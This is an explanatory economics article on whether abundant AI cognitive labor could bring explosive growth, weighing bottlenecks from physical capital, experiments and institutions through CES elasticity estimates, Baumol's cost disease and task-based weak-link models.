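# Physical capital, experiments and institutions as limits on output when labor is abundant

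## What is the objection that cheap labor is not enough?

Economic output depends on labor, the machines and buildings used in production, land and natural resources, and knowledge of how to combine them. Artificial intelligence may make cognitive labor very cheap. This is the work of thinking, planning, designing or deciding, whether people or AI systems do it. Some economists and AI researchers expect that a large enough supply of it would bring explosive growth, meaning roughly 30 percent a year or more, about ten times the modern rate. Others object that labor produces little without the other inputs. Even a million brilliant biologists could not cure a disease without laboratories, and abundant cognitive labor would not by itself make laboratories, power plants, trial results or building permits abundant.

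### The copyable worker

A country can get more factories by saving and investing, but it cannot get more workers that way. Economists call an input accumulable if the economy can make more of it by investing, and Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary by a research group that tracks trends in AI, describes labor as probably the only key input that is not accumulable today. AI would make labor accumulable, because a developer trains a model once and each further copy requires only the chips and electricity it runs on. *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) points out that the developer can also choose the best worker and copy that one. An employer of humans has to hire people whose abilities vary.

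The best-known version of the premise comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, an October 2024 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. He imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter," in which the hardware used to train a model then runs millions of copies of it, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed.

Such a country is close in numbers alone. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, estimated that the computing hardware produced over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) using the most capable models of 2026. Together, these agents could easily work more hours than all US knowledge workers. Total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, far faster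 than any human population has ever grown. The cost of a given level of AI performance is also falling 13-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*.

One in five US workers told Epoch AI in 2026 that AI now does work they once gave to a coworker or contractor. But Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that when the group tested six models on its own real work tasks that November, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, none met its standard for an employee. The full premise that AI can stand in for people at most or all tasks is therefore still a forecast.

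The copies also face physical limits. Li and Bye based their count of copies on projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, which AI chips need and manufacturers cannot supply fast enough. They warn that data center construction could delay the hardware's use. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it.

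Erdil and Besiroglu used a simple model without technological progress to estimate how cheap a digital worker would have to be to transform growth. In the model, the economy saves a share s of its output and divides the savings between AI workers and ordinary capital. Output then grows by more than 30 percent a year if the hardware and electricity for one human-equivalent worker cost no more than s^(10/7) × 150,000 dollars. Assuming that the human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second, they put the cost at about 15,000 dollars per worker at 2023 prices, so saving a fifth of output would be enough. If the brain performs ten times as many operations, explosive growth looks unlikely at those prices, though hardware gets cheaper every year. The calculation omits robots and the effect of a surge in demand on chip prices. It also assumes that money can be turned into workers and machines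 fairly quickly. Erdil and Besiroglu found that delays of a few years lower the growth rate only a little, but critics doubt that money can buy every necessary input at all.

### A hundred cooks and one oven

Suppose a bakery has one oven, which can bake at most 40 loaves an hour, and each cook can prepare ten loaves an hour. The bakery's production function is the rule that gives its output for any number of cooks and ovens. One cook produces ten loaves an hour, four produce 40, and a hundred still produce 40. The marginal product of a cook, the extra output from adding one more while everything else stays the same, is ten loaves an hour for each of the first four cooks and zero for any after that. Cooks and ovens are complements, meaning that each raises the value of the other and cannot easily replace it. Once four cooks are at work, the oven is the binding constraint, the input whose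 scarcity determines output.

A factor share is the part of total income that goes to one input, and it is larger when that input is scarce. When a hundred cooks compete for four useful places in a kitchen, wages collapse and most of the income goes to the owner of the oven. In the economy at large, labor still gets the larger share, 70 percent in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculations. This implies that 1 percent more labor would add about 0.7 percent to output. The figure is much less reliable for predicting the effect of a hundredfold increase, because labor's share would shrink as labor became plentiful, at least while labor and capital remain complements.

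Both sides of the argument accept the standard economic account, which Trammell and Korinek (2023) set out in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*. In this account, the scarcer factor holds output back, and labor has been that factor because capital accumulates while labor does not. Optimists about growth conclude that removing the labor constraint would let the economy grow faster. The objection is that another constraint would soon limit output instead. Amodei, who is mostly optimistic, compares the situation to an air force that keeps hiring pilots after it has run out of planes. He proposes that economists study the "marginal returns to intelligence" as they study those to labor or land.

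What the ninety-six idle cooks can do about the oven depends on three questions, which arguments about AI often run together.

1. Can labor replace the scarce input? The cooks might sell salads, or find a way of loading the oven that fits in ten more loaves.
2. Can labor make more of the scarce input? They might build a second oven.
3. How long does either take?

Intelligence may be a poor substitute for an input but still help produce more of it. In Amodei's example, particle physicists have plenty of theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Greater intelligence would hardly substitute for the data. It might speed up the construction of a bigger accelerator, but progress would then depend on how many years that takes. Amodei expects that other inputs will usually limit intelligence heavily at first, and that it will get around most of these limits over time.

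The inputs that might limit output when labor is abundant fall into three groups. Physical inputs include machines, buildings, chips and energy. Investment can produce more of them, but this takes time. Informational inputs include experiments, clinical trials and elapsed time, which yield knowledge that people can get only by trying something and waiting for the result. Money can pay for a hundred trials at once, but a five-year outcome still takes five years to observe. Institutional inputs include permits, approvals and liability (legal responsibility for harm). Changing a rule takes almost no material, but it requires the consent of people who may have good reasons to refuse. Amodei adds two limits that no investment can remove: the laws of physics and the unpredictability of chaotic systems.

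### From Baumol's cost disease to AI

The idea that the slow parts of an economy hold back the fast ones is much older than the present argument. Baumol's *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967) divides economic activities into two kinds. In progressive activities, such as manufacturing, output per hour of labor rises steadily. In nonprogressive ones, it can rise only occasionally, because the labor is more or less the product. A half-hour horn quintet takes five players half an hour, and audiences would object if only three performed it. The players' pay must still keep up with pay elsewhere. Chicago Booth's *Diagnosing William Baumol's Cost Disease* gives the example of a string quartet whose cellist would otherwise leave for a better-paid job.

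Baumol's model is short. Let productivity in the progressive sector grow at rate r, let it stand still in the other, and let wages in both rise at rate r. The cost of a manufactured good then stays constant while the cost of a concert rises at rate r without limit. This is the cost disease. If customers respond by giving up concerts, the nonprogressive sector dwindles. If they insist on having both products in the old proportion, workers must keep moving into the sector that does not improve, and with a constant labor force total output grows at

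r / (1 + K·e^(rt)),

where K is the number of workers in the nonprogressive sector for each worker in the progressive one at the start, and t is time in years. With r at 2 percent and the workforce evenly split, growth begins at 1 percent a year. After a century it is down to about 0.24 percent, and 88 percent of the workers are in the nonprogressive sector.

The result holds only if people keep wanting the slow product and it stays slow. Both conditions are disputed for AI. *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a sceptical 2023 essay in The Gradient, gives the modern version of the argument, using an economy that produces only opinion pieces and buildings. If AI makes writing a hundred times faster and does nothing for construction, the economy may only double in size. The arithmetic can be reconstructed by assuming that each product originally took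 half of all working hours. Nearly all the writers are then free to build, which roughly doubles the number of builders and so the number of buildings.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied Baumol's reasoning to research itself. In a passage that The Gradient quotes, they argue that growth is constrained by "what is essential and yet hard to improve". For example, even if an AI system could summarize every paper in a field overnight, somebody would still have to pipette fluids into test tubes before the next paper could be written.

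### Where the two sides part

The fullest direct exchange on the question is *The Great Inflection*, a June 2023 debate between the economist Matt Clancy and the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, who co-wrote the review already cited. They debated what would follow if AI could do most or all of the tasks that people do. They defined explosive growth as at least ten times the past century's yearly rate, sustained for a decade or more. Besiroglu put its probability at 65 percent and Clancy at 10 to 20 percent.

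Clancy began with a model from Aghion, Jones and Jones. In the model, invention consists of many tasks, all of them necessary, and each takes 1 percent more hours every year because discoveries get harder. If machines take over 1 percent of the tasks each year, the people they free move to the remaining tasks. This just offsets the growing difficulty, so growth stays at 2 percent. That would explain why a century of automation has not accelerated growth. Explosive growth would require automation to go much faster or to reach every task.

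Besiroglu accepted the mechanism but disputed its strength. If three quarters of all tasks were automated, perhaps ten times as many digital workers would have the same effect as doubling all human inputs, and investment in chips can deliver that increase. Earlier machines each took over a small part of production and forced costly changes around it, whereas a general AI could take on many tasks at once.

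Clancy replied that "a billion little bottlenecks" would slow the takeover. Crops need a season to grow. A robot may have to learn a trade at the pace of a human apprentice, because the data it needs arrive no faster. Drugs need trials, buildings need planning permission and many professions require a license. Clancy did not think any one of these could stop explosive growth by itself; the argument depends on their combined effect. Sectors that face none of these obstacles may well grow quickly, but unless demand for their products expands greatly, those products become cheap and make up a shrinking share of the economy, much as in Baumol's model.

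Besiroglu answered that a thousandfold increase in research effort would also change the obstacles. Engineers could launch tens or hundreds of rocket designs at about the same time instead of one a year, and simulations could replace some experiments. Besiroglu argued that anyone who names a particular resource as the limit must show that it is vital, that it is extremely hard to replace even with much better technology, and that formidable efforts would fail to raise its supply by, say, a factor of ten. Clancy found these replies speculative.

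The test helps guard against vague claims of scarcity, but it misses part of Clancy's case because it examines resources one at a time and ignores how long their supply takes to grow. If an economy needs an input in fixed proportion to output and can raise its supply tenfold in thirty years, the input is not a bottleneck under the test, yet it limits growth to about 8 percent a year over that period. Clancy's list, however, contains no quantities, so readers cannot tell from it whether the bottlenecks add up to a delay of five years or fifty.

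In their review, Erdil and Besiroglu tried to quantify nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, scarce physical inputs and slow automation. They judged each either "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to block it. They concluded that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not, given AI that can do most or all tasks, and that a probability below 20 percent is unreasonably low. Clancy's estimate is 20 percent or lower.

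Nine obstacles that are each unlikely to block explosive growth can together leave only even odds of it. If each had an independent 10 percent chance of blocking it, at least one would do so 61 percent of the time, which illustrates Clancy's point that small chances add up. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the obstacles are not independent, because all of them depend on how much a vast amount of intelligence can accomplish. If it can find a way around one bottleneck, it can probably find a way around the next. Clancy ended the debate on nearly the same question but leaned the other way, suspecting that intelligence may be "too weak a light to see very far".

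The review's case on physical inputs is weaker than its verdict suggests. Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that energy use could grow about a thousandfold before it matched the sunlight falling on Earth, and that built-up land could grow about a hundredfold. These ceilings address the worry that the planet will run out of something, but not how fast anyone can build the solar panels. Erdil and Besiroglu treat that as a separate matter, the growth of the capital stock, and see no reason for investment delays to prevent explosive growth if the world can expand its physical capital by 30 percent a year. It is much harder to say whether the world can do that, and they call the detailed evidence on scarce inputs "somewhat ambiguous".

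## How much can output rise if only labor grows?

The bakery is an extreme case, because no number of cooks can do an oven's work. In most production, extra workers can partly make up for a shortage of machines. A farm short of tractors can hire more hands, and a factory short of machines can use more workers to run the ones it has through the night and repair them sooner. How far output can rise when only labor grows depends on how much workers can make up for the missing machines.

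Economists measure it with the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). If firms use half a percent more machines per worker when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the cost of renting machines, σ is 0.5. When σ is 0, firms use machines and workers in fixed proportions whatever the prices, as the bakery must. Labor and capital are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

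### The formula and its ceiling

The CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution") turns σ into a prediction of output. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, give a version that compares everything with a starting year. Without its productivity terms, it is

Y/Y₀ = [π·(K/K₀)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−π)·(L/L₀)^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here Y is output, K is the stock of physical capital and L is labor. The subscript 0 marks starting-year values, and π is capital's share of income in that year. The formula includes this share because it measures how strongly output responds to a little more capital. Oberfield and Raval (2021), in *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, put labor's share of US income at 0.70 in 1970 and 0.62 in 2011, so 0.4 is a reasonable round figure for capital's share.

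Now hold capital at its starting level and let labor grow. The first term in the brackets stays at π. If σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, and a large number raised to a negative power is close to zero. The labor term therefore shrinks toward nothing as L grows, and output approaches

Y/Y₀ = (1/π)^(σ/(1−σ)).

When σ is below 1, output can rise to at most (1/π)^(σ/(1 − σ)) times its starting level. With π = 0.4, 1/π is 2.5. At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so the ceiling is 2.5 times the starting output. At σ = 0.7 the exponent is 7/3 and the ceiling is about 8.5 times, and at σ = 0.9 the exponent is 9 and the ceiling is about 3,800 times. At σ = 1 the production function becomes Cobb-Douglas, in which output is proportional to L^0.6 and has no ceiling.

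The table gives output as a multiple of its starting level when labor grows and capital does not.

| σ | Labor ×2 | Labor ×10 | Labor ×100 | Labor ×1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 7.1 | 8.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 12 | 33 | 3,800 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 16 | 63 | none |

The ceiling on output is about 1,500 times higher at σ = 0.9 than at 0.5, but a hundredfold rise in labor produces only about five times as much output at 0.9 as at 0.5, because an economy with a high ceiling approaches it very slowly as labor grows. Reaching half the ceiling takes 1.5 times the original labor at σ = 0.5, about 31 times at 0.7, and nearly 300 billion times at 0.9. Whether a ceiling exists can therefore matter much less than it seems to, since an economy with σ = 0.9 has one in principle but would never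 come near it.

Even the output gains in the lower rows are large by ordinary standards. An economy growing at 2 percent a year needs about 46 years to reach 2.5 times its starting output. If labor rose a hundredfold over ten years while capital stayed fixed, output would grow by about 9 percent a year at σ = 0.5, 18 percent at 0.7, 28 percent at 0.9 and 32 percent at 1. Only the last rate meets the usual standard for explosive growth, and in every case growth would fade once labor stopped growing.

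The results also depend on capital's share. If that share is 0.3, which matches the 70 percent labor share in Erdil and Besiroglu's calculations, the ceiling at σ = 0.7 is about 17 instead of 8.5.

The full formula multiplies each input by its own productivity term. A worker who thinks twice as fast counts as two workers, so gains in speed and skill don't raise the ceiling if they only make labor more effective. But anything that doubles what a machine can do doubles the ceiling, just as a second machine would. Under this formula, cheap cognitive labor can therefore raise the ceiling in two ways. It can help build more capital, at a pace that depends on how fast factories can multiply, or it can find ways to get more out of existing capital.

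### Measuring the elasticity

Measuring σ is hard because prices and technology change together. In US private industry from 1987 to 2021, capital per unit of labor grew by 1.7 percent a year, while wages grew by 0.9 percent a year relative to the rental price of capital (Young 2025, *Cointegrated Factor Augmenting Productivity Growth and Task Based Technical Change*). If technology had favored neither input, σ would be 1.7/0.9, or about 1.9. But firms may also have added machines because the machines could do more of the work, not only because workers cost more. If σ is 0.5, higher wages explain about 0.45 points of the 1.7, and changes in technology explain the rest. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez proved in 1978 that it is impossible to tell which account is right from data on output, inputs and marginal products alone, so every estimate from such data needs a further assumption.

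Oberfield and Raval avoid part of the problem by comparing places instead of years. They use the US Census of Manufactures, which covers more than 180,000 plants in each round. Wages differ persistently between local labor markets, but a machine costs roughly the same anywhere in the country. Plants in high-wage areas should therefore use more capital relative to labor, and σ can be estimated from the size of the difference. Because local technology might itself have raised local wages, they repeated the exercise using only wage differences they could trace to other causes, such as a pleasant climate, which makes workers willing to accept lower pay. The results changed little. For a single plant, σ is roughly between 0.3 and 0.5.

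The economy as a whole can substitute more than a single plant can. When wages rise, plants that rely on machines can undercut plants that rely on people, and customers move to them. In Oberfield and Raval's basic model, the combined elasticity is

σ(total) = (1−χ)·σ(plant) + χ·ε,

where ε measures how strongly customers switch between products when prices change. The index χ measures how much plants differ in their use of capital. It is 0 if they are all alike and 1 if some use only capital and the others only labor. In US manufacturing it averages about 0.1. With a plant-level elasticity of 0.43, the average for 1987, and a value of 2.9 for ε (after an allowance for purchased materials), the formula gives 0.68 for a typical industry. Shifts between industries raise it to 0.72 for manufacturing as a whole.

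The elasticity of substitution of 0.7 that often appears in arguments about AI comes from Oberfield and Raval's 2014 working paper, which found that it had been stable since 1970. The published version gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7 and a decline from 0.72 in 1987 to 0.54 in 2007. With a capital share of 0.4, this seemingly small decline lowers the ceiling on output from about 10.6 times its starting level to 2.9 times.

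Gechert and colleagues collected all the published estimates of the elasticity they could find, 3,186 from 121 studies. The average is 0.9 when each study counts equally, which seems to support the Cobb-Douglas formula, but they argue that much of this is due to publication bias. A negative elasticity makes no sense, so a researcher who finds one tries another method or leaves it out. An estimate that is too high by the same amount looks plausible and gets published. If researchers do this, imprecise studies should report higher values on average than precise ones, and they do. Gechert and colleagues fitted a line relating each estimate to its standard error and estimated that a perfectly precise study would find about 0.5. Four more elaborate methods gave values between 0.43 and 0.55.

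They then gave more weight to the studies they considered better designed, which lowered the figure to 0.3, with an upper bound of 0.6. This step is more open to dispute, as they acknowledge. It depends mainly on preferring comparisons between industries to comparisons between countries, and on preferring methods that use the price of capital as well as the wage. Comparisons between industries miss the substitution that occurs when whole industries grow or shrink, but in Oberfield and Raval's data this adds only about 0.04, which is too little to bring the figure near 1.

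Young's own estimate is also low. He used data on 61 US private industries and further assumed that random shocks to the productivity of capital, labor and purchased inputs are unrelated. He calls this assumption "heroic" and tests how much his conclusions depend on it. The two versions of his model that fit best give a σ of about 0.43 and 0.47, and the versions that force σ above 1 fit less well. He also cites a second meta-analysis, which covers 2,419 estimates for the United States, by Knoblach, Roessler and Zwerschke, who consider values from 0.45 to 0.87 plausible. At the bottom of that range, a hundredfold rise in labor doubles output, and at the top it multiplies output by 11. However much labor grows, output can rise to at most about 2.1 times its starting level at the bottom of the range and about 460 times at the top.

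Some well-known estimates are above 1. Karabarbounis and Neiman found 1.25 by comparing how the price of capital goods changed in different countries, and Thomas Piketty estimated 1.3 to 1.6. At 1.25, a hundredfold rise in labor would multiply output by about 25, and output would have no ceiling. But Gechert and colleagues cite later work that attributes the Karabarbounis and Neiman figure to biases in its method, and only about a fifth of the estimates they collected are above 1. On balance, the evidence favors a value between about 0.3 and 0.7 for an economy with today's technology. The low end depends on contestable choices about method, and the high end is based on manufacturing alone.

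All of these estimates count very different things as capital. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) argues that K combines too many kinds of capital to be very informative about AI in particular. Jerbashian (2026), in *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, separates them and finds that in Europe computing equipment and intellectual property together are substitutes for labor, while traditional capital is a complement. The 2024 version of the paper used data for nine countries from 1996 to 2020.

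This division suits the argument about AI. AI systems run on chips and software, which national accounts count as capital even when they do the work of a clerk. Trammell and Korinek model this with a production function that splits the capital stock into equipment and robots and adds the robots to the human workforce. If computing capital can stand in for people, it is fair to describe AI as providing more labor, and that labor works mostly with traditional capital. Jerbashian's result suggests that σ is below 1 for traditional capital. Because AI workers are themselves capital, adding them also uses up investment that could have gone into equipment.

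### Old machines and new designs

An existing machine usually needs a set number of operators. Before ordering a machine, a firm can choose among many designs, some of which need more operators than others. Substituting labor for capital is therefore harder in the short run than in the long run.

Energy is a familiar example. When oil prices jumped in the 1970s, drivers still owned cars designed for cheap gasoline. They could drive less, but their cars burned as much fuel per mile as before. Fuel use per mile fell over the following years as more economical models replaced the old ones, though new US fuel-economy standards also contributed.

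Oberfield and Raval measured the same difference between short-run and long-run elasticities for capital and labor by following individual plants at five-year intervals. Within a plant, the elasticity was 0.21 in the short run and 0.34 in the long run. Comparisons between places, which also reflect plants opening and closing, gave the 0.3 to 0.5 mentioned earlier. Including the movement of customers between plants raised the estimate to between 0.5 and 0.7. Capital limits output less with each further kind of adjustment. In the CES formula with capital's share at 0.4, the ceiling is 1.3 times the starting output at σ = 0.21, 1.6 times at 0.34 and 8.5 times at 0.7.

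These figures exclude inventions that firms make in response to price changes. If labor became very cheap, inventors would have a larger market for methods that use a lot of it. Oberfield and Raval show in a model that if σ starts below 1, such inventions raise it, but not above 1. Their measured values are then the lower limit for σ in the long run, and 1 is the upper limit. The model does not determine where σ would settle within this range, and the table above shows how much the results depend on it.

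Some economists think σ is very close to 1 in the long run. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note on whether AI could rapidly improve itself, draws on a hypothesis by the economist Charles Jones. Under this hypothesis, firms cannot make good use of many new workers in the short run because they have too little equipment. Over time, they invent production processes suited to the new balance of inputs, and the economy then behaves as Cobb-Douglas predicts. The main evidence is that labor's share of income stayed roughly constant for much of the twentieth century, although capital per worker grew enormously. If σ were well below 1 and technology had not changed, labor's share should have risen.

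Constant shares are weaker evidence than they appear, because a second explanation fits them equally well. Trammell and Korinek point out that shares can stay constant with σ at or below 1 if technical progress makes labor more productive, so that effective labor grows as fast as capital. They add that there is reason to expect such progress, because inventions that raise labor's productivity tend to be more profitable when labor is the scarce input. Labor's share has also stopped being constant. In US manufacturing, it fell from about 0.73 in 1970 to 0.55 in 2011.

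A firm also has to pay to reorganize. *Not a Typical Firm* (Hubmer and Restrepo, 2023) models firms that pay a fixed cost for each task they automate. When machines become cheaper, large firms automate more tasks because they can spread the cost over more output, while the median firm still relies on workers. This matches US manufacturing and retail, where labor's share fell in total but rose at the median firm. An estimate based on typical firms may therefore understate how much the whole economy can substitute between capital and labor. Reorganizing production around abundant AI labor would presumably have fixed costs too, in which case the largest firms would again move first.

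### From a twofold change to a thousandfold one

Forethought's strongest criticism of the estimates is that applying them to AI means assuming σ stays the same while the ratio of labor to capital changes by a factor of a hundred or a thousand. In the economies studied, the ratio typically varies by a factor of about two. Forethought's note is about AI research, where computing power serves as capital, but the criticism applies equally to factories.

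In the table above, doubling labor multiplies output by 1.43 if σ is 0.5 and by 1.52 if σ is 1, a difference of about 6 percent. The two curves nearly coincide over the observed range. Economists can still tell them apart by looking at wages and income shares, but this only gives them the slope of the curve near where the economy is now. They have no data on whether the curve keeps that shape farther out. Models with a constant elasticity of substitution assume that it does because this makes the mathematics convenient, and that assumption largely determines the predicted output for a thousandfold change in labor.

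Modelers still use these estimates because they have nothing better. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation, uses a σ of about 0.6 between its labor inputs, which is near the middle of the range that Knoblach and colleagues give for capital and labor. To allow for uncertainty, it lets σ vary from about 0.17 to 0.83. In the capital-labor formula with π = 0.4, that range would put the ceiling anywhere between 1.2 and 98 times the starting output.

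The true elasticity could be higher for large changes than for small ones. The economist Hendrik Houthakker showed how, by proving that an economy can behave as if σ were 1 even when every production unit uses fixed proportions and so has a σ of 0, provided that the units vary widely enough in how many workers they use per machine. When labor becomes plentiful, the units that use a lot of it expand. More cooks would add nothing to the output of a thousand bakeries with identical ovens, but they would add a good deal in an economy that also had kitchens, food stalls and caterers.

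The assortment in US manufacturing is much too narrow for this. Oberfield and Raval found that the index χ was below 0.2 in every industry in 1987, and that the movement of business between plants accounts for only about a third of all substitution. But their data cover only the methods that firms use when labor is expensive. No firm runs a factory that needs a thousand engineers for each machine, because none could afford it. If engineers were nearly free, some such methods might be worth using. An inspection system could examine every weld and plan a separate repair for each, and a workshop could redesign a part every time it made one.

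Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, describe the same possibility in terms of tasks. In their model, either capital or labor can perform a task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. When firms can switch between them, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is no longer σ, the elasticity between tasks. Jones and Tonetti assume that tasks move only from labor to capital, which is a sensible simplification for a history in which wages rose. Cheap AI labor might move some tasks back to labor. For instance, a firm might replace an expensive measuring instrument with a cheap one and a great deal of analysis.

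The elasticity may also be lower for AI than the estimates suggest, because the estimates reflect the substitution of human physical work for machines. When a plant in Oberfield and Raval's data uses more people per machine because local wages are low, many of the extra people carry, assemble, clean and repair. An AI system without a body can do none of these tasks. Robots can, but they are physical capital and have to be built.

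The share of income that goes to the fixed inputs should then include manual labor as well as capital. Suppose, for illustration, that cognitive work earns half of all labor income. If capital earns 0.4 of total income, cognitive labor earns 0.3, and the inputs that do not grow earn 0.7. Replacing 0.4 with 0.7 in the formula lowers every result sharply. The ceiling falls to 1.4 at σ = 0.5, to 2.3 at 0.7 and to about 25 at 0.9. A hundredfold rise in cognitive labor now multiplies output by 1.4, 2.0 and 3.2 at those values of σ, and by 4.0 at σ = 1. No study cited here measures σ between cognitive labor and the other inputs, so these figures show only how much the results depend on the definition of labor. They suggest that the first table overstates how much AI can raise output until robots are abundant too.

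Some requirements also have a fixed physical minimum. Melting a ton of steel takes a certain amount of energy, however good the engineering. A plant that wastes half its fuel can save a lot through better planning, so substitution looks easy at first. As the plant approaches the physical minimum, further planning saves almost nothing and σ falls toward 0. The formula cannot represent this decline because it treats σ as constant.

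Forethought also questions the estimates because they reflect more workers but not smarter or faster ones. In the CES formula, as explained above, greater intelligence doesn't change the ceiling if it merely multiplies labor, but it makes a large difference if it raises the productivity of capital, for example by finding a chemical process that gets twice the output from the same reactor. In Young's best-fitting model, the measured productivity of US capital fell by about 1 percent a year between 1987 and 2021, but Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines have improved at the tasks they perform at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have. These findings are compatible because automation keeps spreading capital over new tasks. Each task gets a smaller share of the capital, so the measured productivity of the total can fall even as every machine gets better. Neither finding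 measures how much output a sudden surplus of intelligence could get from a fixed stock of machines.

The widest natural variation in labor per machine is between rich and poor countries. Oberfield and Raval's working paper found a considerably higher elasticity in less-developed countries than in the United States. Estimates based on comparisons between countries also tend to be higher, but Gechert and colleagues trust these least because countries differ in much besides their wages. The evidence covering the largest changes thus tends to support the optimists, but it is also among the weakest. Even in the poorest countries, it covers only additional human workers with ordinary human abilities.

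The optimistic case also depends on how quickly production can change. Forethought argues that the reorganization Jones describes need not take decades, because fast-thinking AI systems could work out new methods in days or weeks. That is plausible for AI research, where a new method is often just new software, but a new method in a steelworks or chip factory often requires new equipment. *GATE* assumes that capital wears out at 6.5 percent a year, and at that rate about half of today's machines and buildings would still be in use after ten years. If firms replaced equipment only as it wore out, the economy would spend its first years of abundant AI labor with an elasticity closer to the short-run estimates than to 1. Cheap labor would give firms good reason to scrap old plants early, but they could do so only as fast as they could build new ones.

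## If nearly every task is automated, do the remaining ones hold growth back?

The CES formula treats labor as a single input, but AI takes over work task by task. It may translate a contract or plan a delivery route long before it can rewire an old house, and a firm that needs all three still has to find an electrician. Economists therefore also study automation with task models, in which output depends on many tasks, each done by people or machines. If machines came to do nearly all of these tasks at almost no cost, growth would depend on the few left to people.

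### The weak-links model

The idea of weak links goes back to Michael Kremer's O-ring theory of economic development (1993). Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) traces the name to the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its O-rings, the rubber seals in its booster rockets, too brittle to hold. Kremer's model multiplies the quality of all the tasks together, so one failure can destroy the value of everything else. Economists now use "weak link" to mean a task that production cannot do without and that improves slowly.

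Aghion, Jones and Jones, whose model of invention Clancy used in his debate with Besiroglu, applied the idea to AI. In their model, machines take over tasks at a given pace, and the tasks that remain can keep growth moderate even when automation is far advanced. Growth can still explode if AI completely takes over the production of both goods and ideas.

Jones and Tonetti build on this by letting machines and people improve at different speeds. With equally important tasks, their production function is

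Y = Z·[sum over all tasks of Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Yᵢ is the amount of task i done, and Z is everything else that affects productivity. Within a task, machines and people are perfect substitutes, so the firm uses whichever is cheaper. The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is below 1, so the term for an abundant task shrinks toward zero, as labor's did in the CES formula. Output then comes to depend on the tasks that are still scarce.

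Nobody has measured this σ well. Jones and Tonetti argue that it must be lower than the elasticity between capital and labor, because that elasticity also reflects firms shifting tasks from people to machines. They settle on 0.3. As further evidence, they point to the share of US business income paid for the use of computers, which fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently, even though computing power had become vastly more plentiful. If computing were a good substitute for other inputs, its share should have risen.

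### Seventy years of automation

To find out how much automation contributed to past growth, Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines did in each decade. No statistical office collects this, so they used Deep Research, a ChatGPT tool that searches sources and writes reports. For each sector, it listed 100 or more essential tasks that a person could in principle do and estimated how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. By these estimates, machines did 33 percent of the tasks in US private business in 1950, 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. On average, machines took over about 1.7 percent of the tasks still done by people each year.

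They combined these shares with official data on output, capital and labor for private business from 1950 to 2023, for agriculture over nearly the same period, and for four industries from 1987 to 2017. What they wanted to explain was total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of capital and labor do not account for. In their model it grows at

baseline + capital's share × (machine improvement − human improvement),

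where the baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and any other source of progress. For private business the numbers are −0.1 + 0.35 × 3.6, or about 1.2 percent a year. Machines, in other words, improved at their tasks 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did at theirs, and this gap accounts for essentially all the growth. In the computer industry the gap was 9.5 points. The low figure for people seems odd at first, but the official data already remove the effect of more schooling. Jones and Tonetti ask how much better a college graduate today is at inverting matrices without a computer than one in 1950, and answer that the difference is probably small.

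Automating a task adds nothing to productivity at first, because a firm switches from workers to a machine when the two cost the same. The gain comes later, as the machine improves. Jones and Tonetti estimated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no more tasks. Productivity growth would have been at least 87 percent lower. Machines would have done the same third of all tasks more and more cheaply, and capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing by 2023 instead of reaching 42 percent.

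These results depend heavily on the chatbot's automation rate. When Jones and Tonetti halve it, the minimum gap between machines and people in private business drops from 3.6 points to 0.1, and the baseline could then explain nearly all productivity growth. They call the measurement "heroic" and plan to repeat it. The loss from freezing automation also depends on σ. It is 57 percent at σ = 0.1 and 134 percent at σ = 0.5, and a loss of 134 percent would mean that productivity had fallen. The qualitative finding that growth came from spreading machines to new tasks is more believable than any of the percentages.

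### What infinite software would add

Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, observes that people have 100 million times more transistors on their desks than in the 1970s and are not 100 million times more productive. The model turns this into a calculation. Suppose AI made one group of tasks infinitely productive overnight and nothing else changed. If that group accounts for a share s of all costs, output rises by a factor of

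(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

This is the same ceiling as in the capital-labor formula, with 1 − s as the share of everything that does not improve. Software is about 2 percent of the US economy. At σ = 0.5, infinite software would multiply output by 1.02, which is why Jones told an audience in May 2026 that it would make the country just 2 percent richer. At σ = 0.3, the gain would be less than 1 percent.

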